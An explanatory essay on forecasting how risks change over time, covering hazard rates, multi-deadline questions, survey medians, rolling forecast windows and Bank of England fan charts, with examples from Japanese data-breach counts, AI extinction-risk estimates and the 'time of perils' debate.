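# Forecasting how a risk changes over time, rather than when one event will happen

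## What does a single date leave out of a risk forecast?

A risk forecast is an estimate of how likely a future harm is, or how large it will be. Insurers, central banks, health agencies and entrants in public forecasting contests all produce them. A forecast is usually either a date, such as the most likely year of the next pandemic, or a probability with a deadline, such as a 10% chance of a recession before the end of next year.

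Dates and deadlines are easy to state and to check afterwards, but they leave out most of what a forecaster may believe about timing. Someone who expects a danger to build slowly over twenty years can give the same date as someone who expects one terrible year with calm before and after. Distinguishing these forecasts requires asking for the whole trajectory, which is the sequence of values that a quantity takes over a period, month by month or year by year.

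People can track some dangers with counts, such as attacks or deaths per month. For others, they can forecast only a probability that changes over time and that no instrument measures.

### A danger that people can count

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days of discovering them. The regulator released preliminary statistics on these reports for the first time in autumn 2026, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the news site Nippon.com. The monthly counts come from the regulator's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"). The daily averages are those counts divided by the number of days in each month.

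| Month in 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

This measured series has the usual faults. The numbers are provisional, financial and telecommunications firms report elsewhere, and when one company handles data for another, both may report the same incident. *Double Trouble* adds that a single attack on a cloud provider can hit many of its customers. The October jump may therefore partly reflect a few attacks with many victims each. Still, the numbers are public, so anyone can check a forecast against them.

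Suppose somebody had asked in April when monthly reports would first pass 200. The answer is a first-passage time, the date at which a path first crosses a given level. Here it was July. A forecaster who said "July" would have been right but would have given the regulator no hint that reports would pass 500 in October. The answer would also have been July if the count had fallen back to 190 in August and stayed there. Asking when reports would first pass 500 helps a bit, but that date leaves out the slow climb before it and whatever comes after.

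The date when a risk crosses a threshold doesn't show whether it will then fall or stay high, and the right response depends on which happens. At the end of October, the Japanese government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, promised a package of emergency countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). Temporary staff and a burst of patching may be enough if October was a spike, but if reports continue at 50 a day, the regulator needs a bigger permanent office.

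Nor does a separate forecast for each month, which is less obvious. Take two future months and call a month "bad" if it brings more than 500 reports. A forecaster gives each month a 50% chance of being bad. Each of these is a marginal distribution: the probabilities for a quantity at one date, taken alone. The joint distribution covers both dates together, including how they depend on each other, and the two marginals leave it wide open:

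- If bad months persist, so that both are bad or neither is, the chance of two bad months is 50% and the chance of at least one is also 50%.
- If the months are independent, the chances are 25% and 75%.
- If a bad month always provokes a clean-up and a quiet month always breeds carelessness, the chances are 0% and 100%.

A regulator who must staff a two-month crisis needs to know which of these the forecaster means. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in finance. A risk manager wants the chance that losses over five days add up to more than 5%. Knowing each day's loss distribution exactly is not enough to calculate this chance, because bad days may cluster or be offset by good ones. They prove that infinitely many joint distributions share the same marginals yet give different probabilities for events that depend on the path,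 including first-passage times.

Their remedy is a path ensemble, a set of complete possible paths that together represent the joint distribution. With 1,000 such paths, one counts how many contain the event. An ensemble also yields the marginals with no further assumptions, whereas going from marginals to paths means adding an assumption about how one date depends on the next. Forecasters often skip this. When Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed recent general-purpose forecasting models, two-thirds of them produced only a single value or a separate distribution for each date. (A chart of percentile bands has the same gap, and can hide a peak for that reason.)

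### A danger that nobody can observe

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reported that public attention to the risk surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

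This is a cumulative probability, the chance that an event has happened by a given date. Behind any cumulative probability lies a path of another quantity, the hazard rate: the chance that the event happens in a period, given that it has not happened before. Machines that wear out make the simplest example. With a hazard of 5% a year, 50 of 1,000 machines fail in the first year. In the second year 5% of the remaining 950 fail, which is 47 or 48. The cumulative probability after two years is therefore 9.75%, slightly less than twice 5%. In general, if the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, then

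cumulative probability by year n = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

The formula turns a path of hazards into a single number for each deadline. Many different paths can give the same number for one deadline, though numbers for several deadlines narrow the possibilities. Hubinger's figure, treated as exactly 10% for simplicity, fits a hazard of about 1.05% in each of the ten years. It also fits a hazard of 10% in any one year and zero in the other nine, or a hazard that doubles every year, from about 0.01% in the first year to about 5.2% in the tenth.

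Hubinger seems to expect a hazard that starts low and rises, though he attached no numbers to it. GDN Online reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about AI that might soon develop and improve itself. Asking for numbers may produce false precision. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI lab a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That is a fair reason not to demand a hazard estimate for every month of the decade, but it doesn't justify stopping at one number when the forecaster already has a view on whether the danger lies mostly in the next two years or mostly later.

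Other well-known estimates have no deadline at all. The same article quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 25% for things going very badly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, calls Hubinger's figure close to a 10% answer from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, but she gives no time limit for the survey figure. A 10% chance of something happening within ten years is much more alarming than a 10% chance of it ever happening.

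Nobody can observe a hazard rate directly, as they can count breach reports, but people can estimate it where many similar things face the same danger. Actuaries know the hazard of dying at 80 because so many people have reached 80. Palaeontologists do something similar with fossil species, whose hazard of extinction looks roughly constant or rises gently with age. There are no such data for a single event that would end the series, such as human extinction. In the blog post *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg applies actuaries' tools to the human species, but grants that too little is known to put numbers on its hazard. He uses the curves for their shape, which is enough to support some practical advice.

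### Two forecasts that agree on the total

Two made-up forecasts cover the same irreversible event. In forecast A, the hazard is 5% every year. In forecast B, it is 1% every year except the fifth, when it is 34%.

| End of year | A: hazard that year | A: cumulative | B: hazard that year | B: cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 5% | 18.5% | 1% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 34% | 36.6% |
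| 6 | 5% | 26.5% | 1% | 37.2% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 1% | 39.7% |

Forecasters A and B both give about a 40% chance of the event by year ten, but asking each for a single date gives a misleading comparison. That date is usually the median, the point by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If the hazards continue beyond year ten as before, A's median falls in year 14 and B's in year 29. B's later date makes the risk look less urgent, yet B's cumulative probability by the end of year five is 14 percentage points higher than A's.

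Suppose a government can buy a safeguard that halves the hazard while it operates. If it is ready only from year six, it lowers the ten-year risk under A from 40.1% to 31.8%, which may well be worth the money. Under B it lowers the risk only from 39.7% to 38.2%. If the safeguard is so expensive that the government can run it for just one year, and it chooses year five, the ten-year risk falls only to 38.6% under A but to 24.2% under B.

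Whether to relax afterwards also depends on the path. If nothing has happened by the end of year five, the chance of the event in the next five years under A is 22.6%, the same as at the start, so the quiet spell is no reason to dismantle anything. Under B the chance is 4.9%, and a government might sensibly move the money elsewhere.

In Sandberg's terms, A is a pure state risk, an ongoing background danger like that from asteroids, and B is mostly a transition risk, a single burst of hazard. He argues that state risks call for early action because an earlier reduction lowers the danger for longer. Halving A's hazard from year one cuts the ten-year risk to 22.4%, compared with 31.8% if the halving starts in year six. The exact date of a transition does not affect the chance of surviving to some later time, provided that the size of the burst and the hazard afterwards do not depend on the date.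 Delay is worthwhile if preparation shrinks the burst, but going early is better if waiting makes it bigger.

Suppose a policy postpones B's dangerous year from year five to year eleven and changes nothing else. The ten-year risk falls from 39.7% to 9.6%, but the eleven-year risk is still 40.3%, the same as without the policy. The six-year delay may or may not have been useful, and the ten-year figure is the same either way.

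### Honest answers to a narrow question

A good scoring system might distinguish A from B. Forecasting has a well-developed theory of scores, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces back to meteorology. The theory's central idea is the proper scoring rule, a score that forecasters optimise, on average, by reporting what they believe.

The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecaster who believes 40% and says 40% expects a penalty of 0.24. Saying 50% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and saying 0% raises it to 0.40. If the score were instead a reward equal to the probability given to the actual outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.52 for honesty and 0.60 for declaring the event impossible. *Evaluating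 time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) points out that forecasts of dates have the same problem, because a reward of this kind favours forecasters who exaggerate their most likely dates. Someone who believed B would do best to announce year five as a certainty, though B gives that year only about a 33% chance.

A proper score gives forecasters their best expected result when they report the probabilities they believe, but only on the question asked. If the only question is whether the event happens by year ten, A receives a Brier penalty of 0.36 if it does and 0.16 if it does not. B receives the same penalties to two decimal places. However carefully the score is chosen, distinguishing A from B requires a question on which their forecasts differ.

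### When one number is enough

Some decisions can be made without knowing the path. For example, a bond might make a single payment at the end of year ten and become worthless if the issuer defaults before then. For a buyer who plans to hold it to the end, a default in year two is as bad as one in year nine. The buyer needs only the cumulative probability at year ten, and A and B imply nearly the same price.

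The example works because default is a single, irreversible event, the loss depends only on whether it comes before the deadline, and the buyer decides once. If the buyer can sell after year four, the path matters again, because most of the ten-year risk is still ahead at that point under A, while under B nearly all of it is, and most of that falls in the next twelve months. The forecast must also be for the right deadline. For a five-year bond, the chance of payment is 77.4% under A and 63.4% under B, and the buyer can't tell which applies from a ten-year forecast of "about 40%". The breach reports don't meet these conditions, because breaches recur and the regulator has to plan for how many there will be and for how long.

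## How can questions with several deadlines reveal a curve of risk?

The easiest way to go beyond a single number is to ask the same question with more than one deadline. Forecasts A and B both put the risk at about 40% by year ten, but they give different probabilities by year four. Two or three cumulative probabilities are enough to draw a rough hazard curve.

### From two deadlines to an annual hazard

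Let F₁ be the probability that an event happens by an early deadline and F₂ the probability that it happens by a later one. The difference, F₂ − F₁, is the chance that it happens between the two. A first event can fall in that second period only if the earlier period passed quietly, which has probability 1 − F₁. The risk in the second period, given a quiet first one, is therefore

q = (F₂ − F₁) / (1 − F₁).

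If the second period lasts n years, the equal annual hazard h that would add up to q satisfies (1 − h)ⁿ = 1 − q, which gives

h = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n).

A forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening by the end of year five and a 28% chance by the end of year ten. For the first five years, q is 10% and h is 2.1% a year. For the next five, q is the additional 18% divided by the 90% chance that the event hasn't happened yet, which is 20%, and h is 4.4% a year. The forecaster therefore expects the annual risk to roughly double after year five.

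As with a single deadline, the result is only an average over each period. Distinguishing a steady risk of 4.4% a year from one year at 20% and four years with no risk would require another deadline within the second five years. For the answers to be consistent, F₂ also can't be smaller than F₁, because anything that has happened by year five has also happened by year ten.

A survey can also fix the probabilities and ask for the dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' answers on when the US, the UK or the EU will block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median dates were 2028 for a 25% chance, 2030 for 50% and 2034 for 75%. Counting from the survey in mid-2026 to the end of each year, these answers imply a hazard of about 11% a year through 2028, 18% a year in 2029 and 2030, and 16% a year from 2031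 to 2034.

### What the extinction tournament's figures imply

The same institute, which studies forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute lists their median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The question defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The formula gives the hazards in the table, with eight years counted to the end of 2030.

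| Period | Superforecasters: cumulative | Superforecasters: hazard per year | AI experts: cumulative | AI experts: hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.00001% | 0.02% | 0.0025% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.03% | 0.0015% | 1.1% | 0.054% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.38% | 0.0070% | 3% | 0.039% |

People usually quote the last cumulative figures, in which the experts' probability is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the experts' hazard is about 36 times the superforecasters' between 2031 and 2050, and less than six times as high after 2050. The superforecasters' hazard is still rising in the second half of the century, while the experts' has begun to fall.

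That reading treats each column as one person's belief, and it need not be. Each figure is the median of the answers for one date, and the person in the middle for 2050 may not be the person in the middle for 2100. Suppose three forecasters each expect one bad decade, but disagree about which:

| Forecaster | By year 10 | By year 20 | By year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| Second | 1% | 20% | 21% |
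| Third | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| Median | 2% | 11% | 21% |

The medians imply a hazard of 2% in the first decade, 9% in the second and 11% in the third, so the danger appears to grow and then level off. None of the three believes this. Readers can't see the problem from the bottom row, because the median of several rising curves always rises too.

Something like this may be happening in the tournament. The superforecasters also gave median probabilities of 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%, for the same three dates, for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of people within five years. Their hazard of catastrophe falls after 2050, from 0.036% to 0.028% a year, while their hazard of extinction more than quadruples. Taken literally, about 4% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction before 2050 and about 25% afterwards. Some superforecasters may believe that catastrophes caused by later AI systems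 are more likely to kill everyone. The increase could equally be an accident of taking the six medians separately.

Computing each person's hazards before summarising them avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2026 for a different quantity, calculating AI's share of all catastrophic risk for each respondent before taking the median. Even then, one curve per group may be the wrong summary when people disagree this much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the forecasts of either the experts or the superforecasters.

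Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on the answer format. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk dropped by six orders of magnitude when the question asked for odds instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. That is probably right, but the superforecasters' figure for 2030 is one in a million, so the first point on their curve is not very reliable.

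In its survey of May and June 2026, the institute asked experts about the same three deadlines for a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, the median estimates are 0.08% by the end of 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, they are 1%, 5% and 10%. In the slow case, the annual hazard rises from about 0.02% before 2031 to 0.05% between 2031 and 2050, then returns to 0.02%. In the rapid case, it stays near 0.2% until 2050 and then halves. Rapid progress therefore multiplies the hazard by about twelve before 2031 and by about five after 2050, a difference that a single figure for 2100 would not show.

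### Answers that barely respond to the deadline

Four of the five curves of AI risk above decline after 2050. This may reflect a belief that the danger will pass, or the way people handle deadlines in general.

In early 2012, during Syria's civil war, the psychologist Barbara Mellers tested whether forecasters adjust for the time allowed. She asked one randomly chosen group how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and another how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters answered 40% and 41%, while superforecasters answered 15% and 24%. The Assad question was an extreme case. Ordinary forecasters adjusted for the time frame on her other questions, but too little.

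The formula turns the ordinary forecasters' answers into a 40% risk in the first three months and, if the regime survived those, a risk of under 2% in the next three. It is hard to imagine anyone holding that view. The superforecasters' answers imply 15% and then about 11%, which is a plausible view of a regime under siege. When people neglect the length of the window, the derived hazard falls sharply over time, whatever they believe about how the risk will change.

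Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 with deadlines 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They suggest that the neglect may arise because people asked for a probability instead judge how strongly the causes push towards the event, for instance how aggressive a government is. That judgement has no time frame, and their answer for the first deadline then anchors their later ones. Their example of a sluggish series is 50%, 60% and 60%, which implies a hazard of 13% a year for the first five years, 4.4% a year for the next five and zero for the last fifteen.

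People also make errors in the other direction. If the risk is a constant 1% a year, the risk over a century is 63.4%. Adding up the yearly figures gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%.

The experts' falling hazards after 2050 are therefore weak evidence that they expect the danger to recede, since neglecting the deadline would produce the same pattern. This bias makes hazards appear to fall, so the superforecasters' rising hazard of extinction is somewhat harder to dismiss.

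### How health economists question a survival curve

Health economists face a similar problem but have far better data. A clinical trial may follow patients for only a few years, but the value of a drug depends on how long they live. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on which treatments the health service should fund, therefore needs survival estimates beyond the end of the trial. *Expert Elicitation for Long-Term Survival Outcomes* (Oakley, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how to get these estimates from clinicians.

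The quantity is the share of patients still alive at a given time, which is one minus the cumulative probability of death. Oakley and colleagues don't recommend, by default, the obvious method of asking an expert for this share at several times and joining up the answers. Once the expert has given a figure for year five, the figure for year ten may reflect little more than a sense of what a smooth curve looks like. The answers also depend on each other, because an expert who learned the true five-year figure would revise the ten-year one.

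They prefer to ask about one time, far enough beyond the data for expert knowledge to matter but not so far that almost everyone will have died. Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a median and two quartiles. The shape of the curve comes from a structured conversation. Experts list whatever could raise the hazard after the trial, then whatever could lower it, considering the patients' characteristics, the course of the disease and how the treatment works. They then say whether they expect a net rise or fall, or don't know. The facilitator records disagreements without pressing for a consensus.

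Experts need some training for this, because survival curves are easy to misread. If 50 of 100 patients are alive after one year and none after two, the yearly hazard has risen from 50% to 100%, but the curve is a straight line and looks like a steady rate of loss. With a constant hazard of 50%, 25 patients would be alive after two years.

The analyst can then check the expert's numbers against the conversation. The analyst assumes that the hazard stays constant from some point late in the trial and calculates the range of survival this would produce. In one example using veterans' data, a constant hazard after day 100 gives survival of between 4% and 23% at day 250. An expert who thinks that survival could well exceed 23%, but doesn't think that the hazard could fall, needs to change one of those opinions. The expert answers before seeing the range, so that it can't act as an anchor.

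This would be easy to apply to forecasts of rare events. Somebody who answers 50%, 60% and 60% could see the hazards those answers imply and say whether they meant them. Few people seem to do this even in medicine, where most NICE appraisals have not used structured elicitation.

### Deadlines with prices

Prediction markets can provide probabilities for several deadlines without a survey. Suppose one contract pays $1 if an event happens by the end of March and trades at 8 cents, while another pays $1 if it happens by the end of June and trades at 17 cents. If we read the prices as probabilities, the risk from April to June, given that the event hasn't happened by the end of March, is (17 − 8)/(100 − 8), or about 10%.

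A credit default swap insures against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults before the contract ends. The premium is roughly the annual hazard multiplied by the share of the debt that a default would destroy. If that share is 60%, a three-year swap at 1.2% a year implies an average hazard of 2%, and a five-year swap at 1.8% implies 3%. Over five years, the hazards add up to about 15 percentage points. The first three years account for 6 of those points, which leaves 9 for the last two years, or 4.5 a year.

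These prices reflect more than beliefs about default. Sellers want extra pay for taking on this risk because defaults tend to happen when other investments are also doing badly, so the implied hazard is usually higher than the actual default rate. The 60% is also an assumption, and the premium depends partly on how easily traders can resell the contract and whether the seller could pay. In prediction markets, prices are distorted by fees, thin trading and the interest that traders forgo while their stakes are locked up. The lost interest matters most for distant deadlines. The method doesn't work for human extinction, because no one could collect on a winning bet.

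### Windows that move with the calendar

A fixed deadline makes a danger harder to monitor because the time left keeps shrinking. A 10% chance of a naval clash by 30 September is a modest risk on 1 July but a serious one on 15 September. Foretell, a forecasting site at Georgetown University, kept reissuing such a question about the South China Sea with new dates, and was on the fourth version when it looked for a better method.

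Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021) describes its solution, a "rolling risk" question about the next six months. The window always starts with the following month, so an answer given in month 1 covers months 2 to 7. If nothing happens by the end of month 7, that answer counts as a forecast of something that didn't happen. If a clash comes in month 9, every forecast from months 3 to 8 counts as a forecast of something that did happen, because their windows include month 9. Foretell also introduced a version for measured quantities such as trade or investment, in which forecasters gave a middle estimate and an 80% range for each of several coming periods.

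Foretell became INFER at the University of Maryland and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed. Its archive contains 298 scored questions and shows how the crowd's forecast on each one changed.

The rolling risk format produces comparable estimates of the current risk each month. A line through those estimates shows a history of short-range forecasts, each made with different information, so it is not a hazard curve, although it looks like one. Forecasts made in January cover only the period through the end of July. To learn what forecasters in January expect for August, someone has to ask them about August in January.

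The moving window also turns a foreseeable one-month spike in risk into a six-month plateau. Suppose everyone knows from the start that the monthly hazard of a clash is 1%, except in month 10, when a disputed naval exercise raises it to 20%. The correct six-month answer is 5.9% in months 1 to 3. It jumps to 23.9% in month 4, when month 10 enters the window, stays there through month 9, and falls back to 5.9% in month 10, when the hazard is highest.

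### When the average has a shape of its own

Even a forecaster who handles deadlines perfectly can report a hazard curve that matches none of the futures he or she considers possible.

Suppose two hypotheses about some danger are equally likely. Under one the hazard stays at 10% a year, and under the other it stays at 0.1%. We can picture this as 1,000 possible worlds, 500 dangerous and 500 safe. In the first year the event happens in an average of 50 dangerous worlds and half of one safe world, so the forecast hazard is 5.05%. After twenty years, the event has still not happened in about 61 dangerous worlds and 490 safe ones. In year 21 it happens in six or seven of these 551, so the forecast hazard is about 1.2%.

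The forecast hazard has fallen by three-quarters, even though the danger doesn't decline under either hypothesis. It has fallen because twenty years without an event make the safe hypothesis much more likely. The lower figure is the correct one to act on in year 21, but more than nine-tenths of it comes from the remaining chance that the dangerous hypothesis is true.

Averaging across possible worlds can also hide a spike in risk. Suppose that exactly one of the next ten years carries a 50% risk, the others carry none, and nobody knows which year it is. Of 1,000 possible worlds, 100 have their risky year in any given year, and the event happens in 50 of those. The hazard in year one is therefore 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. By the start of year ten, the event has not yet happened in 550 worlds, so the hazard is 50 out of 550, or 9.1%. The forecast hazard rises smoothly between those years even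 though every possible world has a spike, and asking about monthly deadlines wouldn't reveal it.

The difference matters to a government with a safeguard that halves the risk but can run for only one year. If the government has to choose the year now, it will probably pick the wrong one, and the total risk drops from 50% to just 47.5%. If a warning system lets it recognise the bad year when it arrives, the total risk drops to 25%, a benefit the smooth curve doesn't show.

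Forecasts of AI risk mix both kinds of hypothesis. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish extinction immediately after an AI takeover from extinction at some later date, for instance because a risk has been building up in the background or because the AI has gained a new capability. They also list estimates, ranging from 2027 to 2047, of when AI might be able to do all economically valuable work. Someone who expects all the danger to come when such AI arrives, but thinks it could arrive at any time in that range, would report a low hump of risk spread over two decades.

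Recovering the shapes requires asking for a separate curve under each hypothesis, along with the probability of each hypothesis. The 2026 survey partly does this by separating slow from rapid AI progress, but each of these cases still averages over many possibilities.

### Will existential risk peak and then fall?

A dispute among philosophers and economists about existential risks depends almost entirely on the shape of such a curve. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some writers hold that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which the risk is high but will fall to a low level if people survive long enough to master their new technologies. The idea is often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan.

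*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows how much depends on that fall. It starts with a model in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then (1 − r)/r centuries, which is 4 centuries at a risk of 20% and 999 at a risk of 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f centuries, whatever r is. Halving a 20% risk is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than halving a 2% risk, but the future it saves is expected to be much shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

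The answer changes a lot if the risk later drops. Each row below assumes a 20% risk this century, and the values follow from Thorstad's formulas.

| Assumed risk per century | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 0.1 centuries |
| 20% for two centuries, then 1% | 1.6 centuries |
| 20% for twenty centuries, then 0.01% | 3.0 centuries |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.01% | 160 centuries |

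The claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value therefore depends on the period of high risk being short, with almost no risk afterwards. A high estimate of risk for this century isn't enough to support that claim. Thorstad argues that this "time of perils" hypothesis is probably false.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) agree that supporters of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will later fall, had mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and they try to provide one. They start from the point that long-term survival is possible only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. A constant hazard, however small, eventually ends in catastrophe, whereas a hazard of 20% in the first century that halves in each later century leaves a 65% chance of surviving for ever.

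Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why the hazard might fall. In their model, new technology makes people richer but more dangerous to themselves, and a planner can give up some consumption to increase safety. A poor society values extra consumption highly and has less to lose, so it accepts the risk. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so it spends more on safety. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard rises and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the inverted U that economists have drawn for inequality and pollution. Faster growth would then usually improve the odds of survival, because it shortens the time spent near the peak.

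Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the current version withstands his criticism. The model does show that it is coherent for risk to rise to a peak and then fall. Whether the real curve has that shape depends on whether governments behave at all like the model's planner, and according to the paper, sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse its result. Its main model also leaves out dangers that come from the speed of change itself, and faster growth has an ambiguous effect on those.

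Adding more deadlines to a survey, even one for every century, can't show whether a forecaster expects the risk itself to fall. A forecaster might give even odds to a constant risk of 20% a century and a constant risk of 0.1%. The reported hazard would then start at 10% and fall towards 0.1%, just as it would in a time of perils. If that curve described a real decline, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 5.6 centuries in Thorstad's model. On the forecaster's view it is worth only 0.1 centuries, because the risk is constant under both hypotheses.

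## What does a fan chart show, and what does it hide?

Questions with several deadlines suit an event that happens once. Inflation and hospital admissions, however, have a new value every month, and a forecaster can be unsure about each value. Such forecasts are usually shown in a fan chart, with a single line for the past and bands for the future. The bands mark percentiles of the forecast at each date, and they normally widen because the distant future is harder to predict.

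The Bank of England pioneered the fan chart in 1996, according to Continuum Economics' *BoE Forecast Report*. The Bank has since changed how it builds the chart, and it published no fan chart for one quarter in 2026.

### How the Bank of England built its fan

From 1997 the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set the UK's interest rates, was responsible for the forecast. For each future quarter they agreed on a most likely rate of inflation, an amount of uncertainty and a skew. To set the uncertainty, they started from the Bank's past forecast errors and asked whether the future looked harder or easier to predict than the past. The skew showed whether inflation was more likely to turn out above or below the most likely rate. To choose it, members went through possible shocks, such as a jump in oil prices, and considered how their view of each might be wrong.

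The Bank turned these judgements into a two-piece normal distribution, which consists of two halves of different bell curves joined at the peak. If μ is the most likely rate, σ₁ the spread below it and σ₂ the spread above it, the density at an inflation rate y is

f(y) = A exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ₁²) for y below μ,

f(y) = A exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ₂²) for y above μ,

where A = √(2/π) / (σ₁ + σ₂).

The constant A makes the total probability equal 1. Both halves use the same A, so they meet at μ. The chance that inflation will be below the most likely rate is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂).

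Suppose the committee thinks 2% inflation is most likely, with a spread of 1 percentage point below and 1.5 above. Inflation then has a 40% chance of being below 2% and a 60% chance of being above it, and the average forecast is 2.4%. The Bank drew its bands outwards from the most likely rate, so a band holding 90% of the probability would run from about 0.4% to 4.5%, with a 4% chance of inflation below the band and a 6% chance of inflation above it.

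The Bank repeats this for every quarter and joins up the edges. In today's charts, the darkest band holds 30% of the probability. A pair of lighter bands, one on each side, adds 30%, and an outer pair adds another 30%, which leaves a 10% chance of an outcome outside the fan. When the committee still used skew, one side of the fan could be wider than the other. *Unknown measures* (2023), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, explains that extra width above the central band meant a greater risk of unexpectedly high inflation.

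Metaculus, a public forecasting site, can show its crowd's forecasts as a "fan graph" when a group of questions asks for the same quantity at several dates. The graph shows the crowd's median and a band for each date. Forecasters answer each date separately, so the line through the medians may not be a path that any of them expects.

### How well the bands have matched events

A fan chart is well calibrated if outcomes fall within each band as often as forecast. Forecasters can test this by finding each outcome's percentile in the earlier forecast. If the forecast gave a 30% chance that inflation would be at or below the rate that actually occurred, the outcome was at the 30th percentile. Over many quarters, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution.

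*Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) applied three tests of this kind, each covering all forecast horizons at once, to the Bank's fans. The inflation fans passed all three, but the fans for GDP growth passed only the test that gives most weight to the nearest quarters. The paper also compared the fans with a statistical method that estimates each percentile directly from indicators such as oil prices and credit conditions. The Bank's inflation fans were more accurate at almost every horizon, though they had no advantage in the tails three years ahead. For GDP, the statistical method did somewhat better in the tails from one year ahead onwards. Three of the paper's seven authors work at the Bank.

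A useful forecast must be well calibrated, and it must also have resolution, which means giving different probabilities in situations that turn out differently. If inflation exceeds its target half the time, someone who always gives a 50% chance of this is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of when it is more likely. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* measured both properties, using the fan charts' implied probabilities that inflation would exceed its target and that growth would exceed 2.5%. The results reinforced earlier evidence of the charts' limitations.

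Crises are a harder test for fan charts. In *Calibrating GDP Fan Charts Using Probit Models*, Turner and Chalaux (2019) skewed the fan according to a model's estimate of the chance of a downturn. Their method clearly beat those of the Bank of England and Sweden's Riksbank for forecasts made just before the 2008 financial crisis. However, a test on one famous recession favours any method that leans towards predicting recessions.

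The next large failure was in the other direction. UK inflation reached about 11% in late 2022, far above the Bank's forecast from August 2021. The shock surprised almost everyone, and *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that even with these errors, the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate compared with common benchmarks.

### The case for abolishing the fan chart

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024). He recommended dropping the fan chart and making more use of scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the future could unfold. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* quotes him as saying that the fan charts have "weak conceptual foundations", get little attention from the public and "should be eliminated".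 He also thought the Bank could communicate most of the charts' useful information more directly.

The conceptual problem is that the width of a fan depended partly on past forecast errors and partly on the committee's opinion about the future, and readers could not separate the two. Aikman and colleagues make the same complaint. The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review, and MNI reports that the Bank accepted all twelve recommendations.

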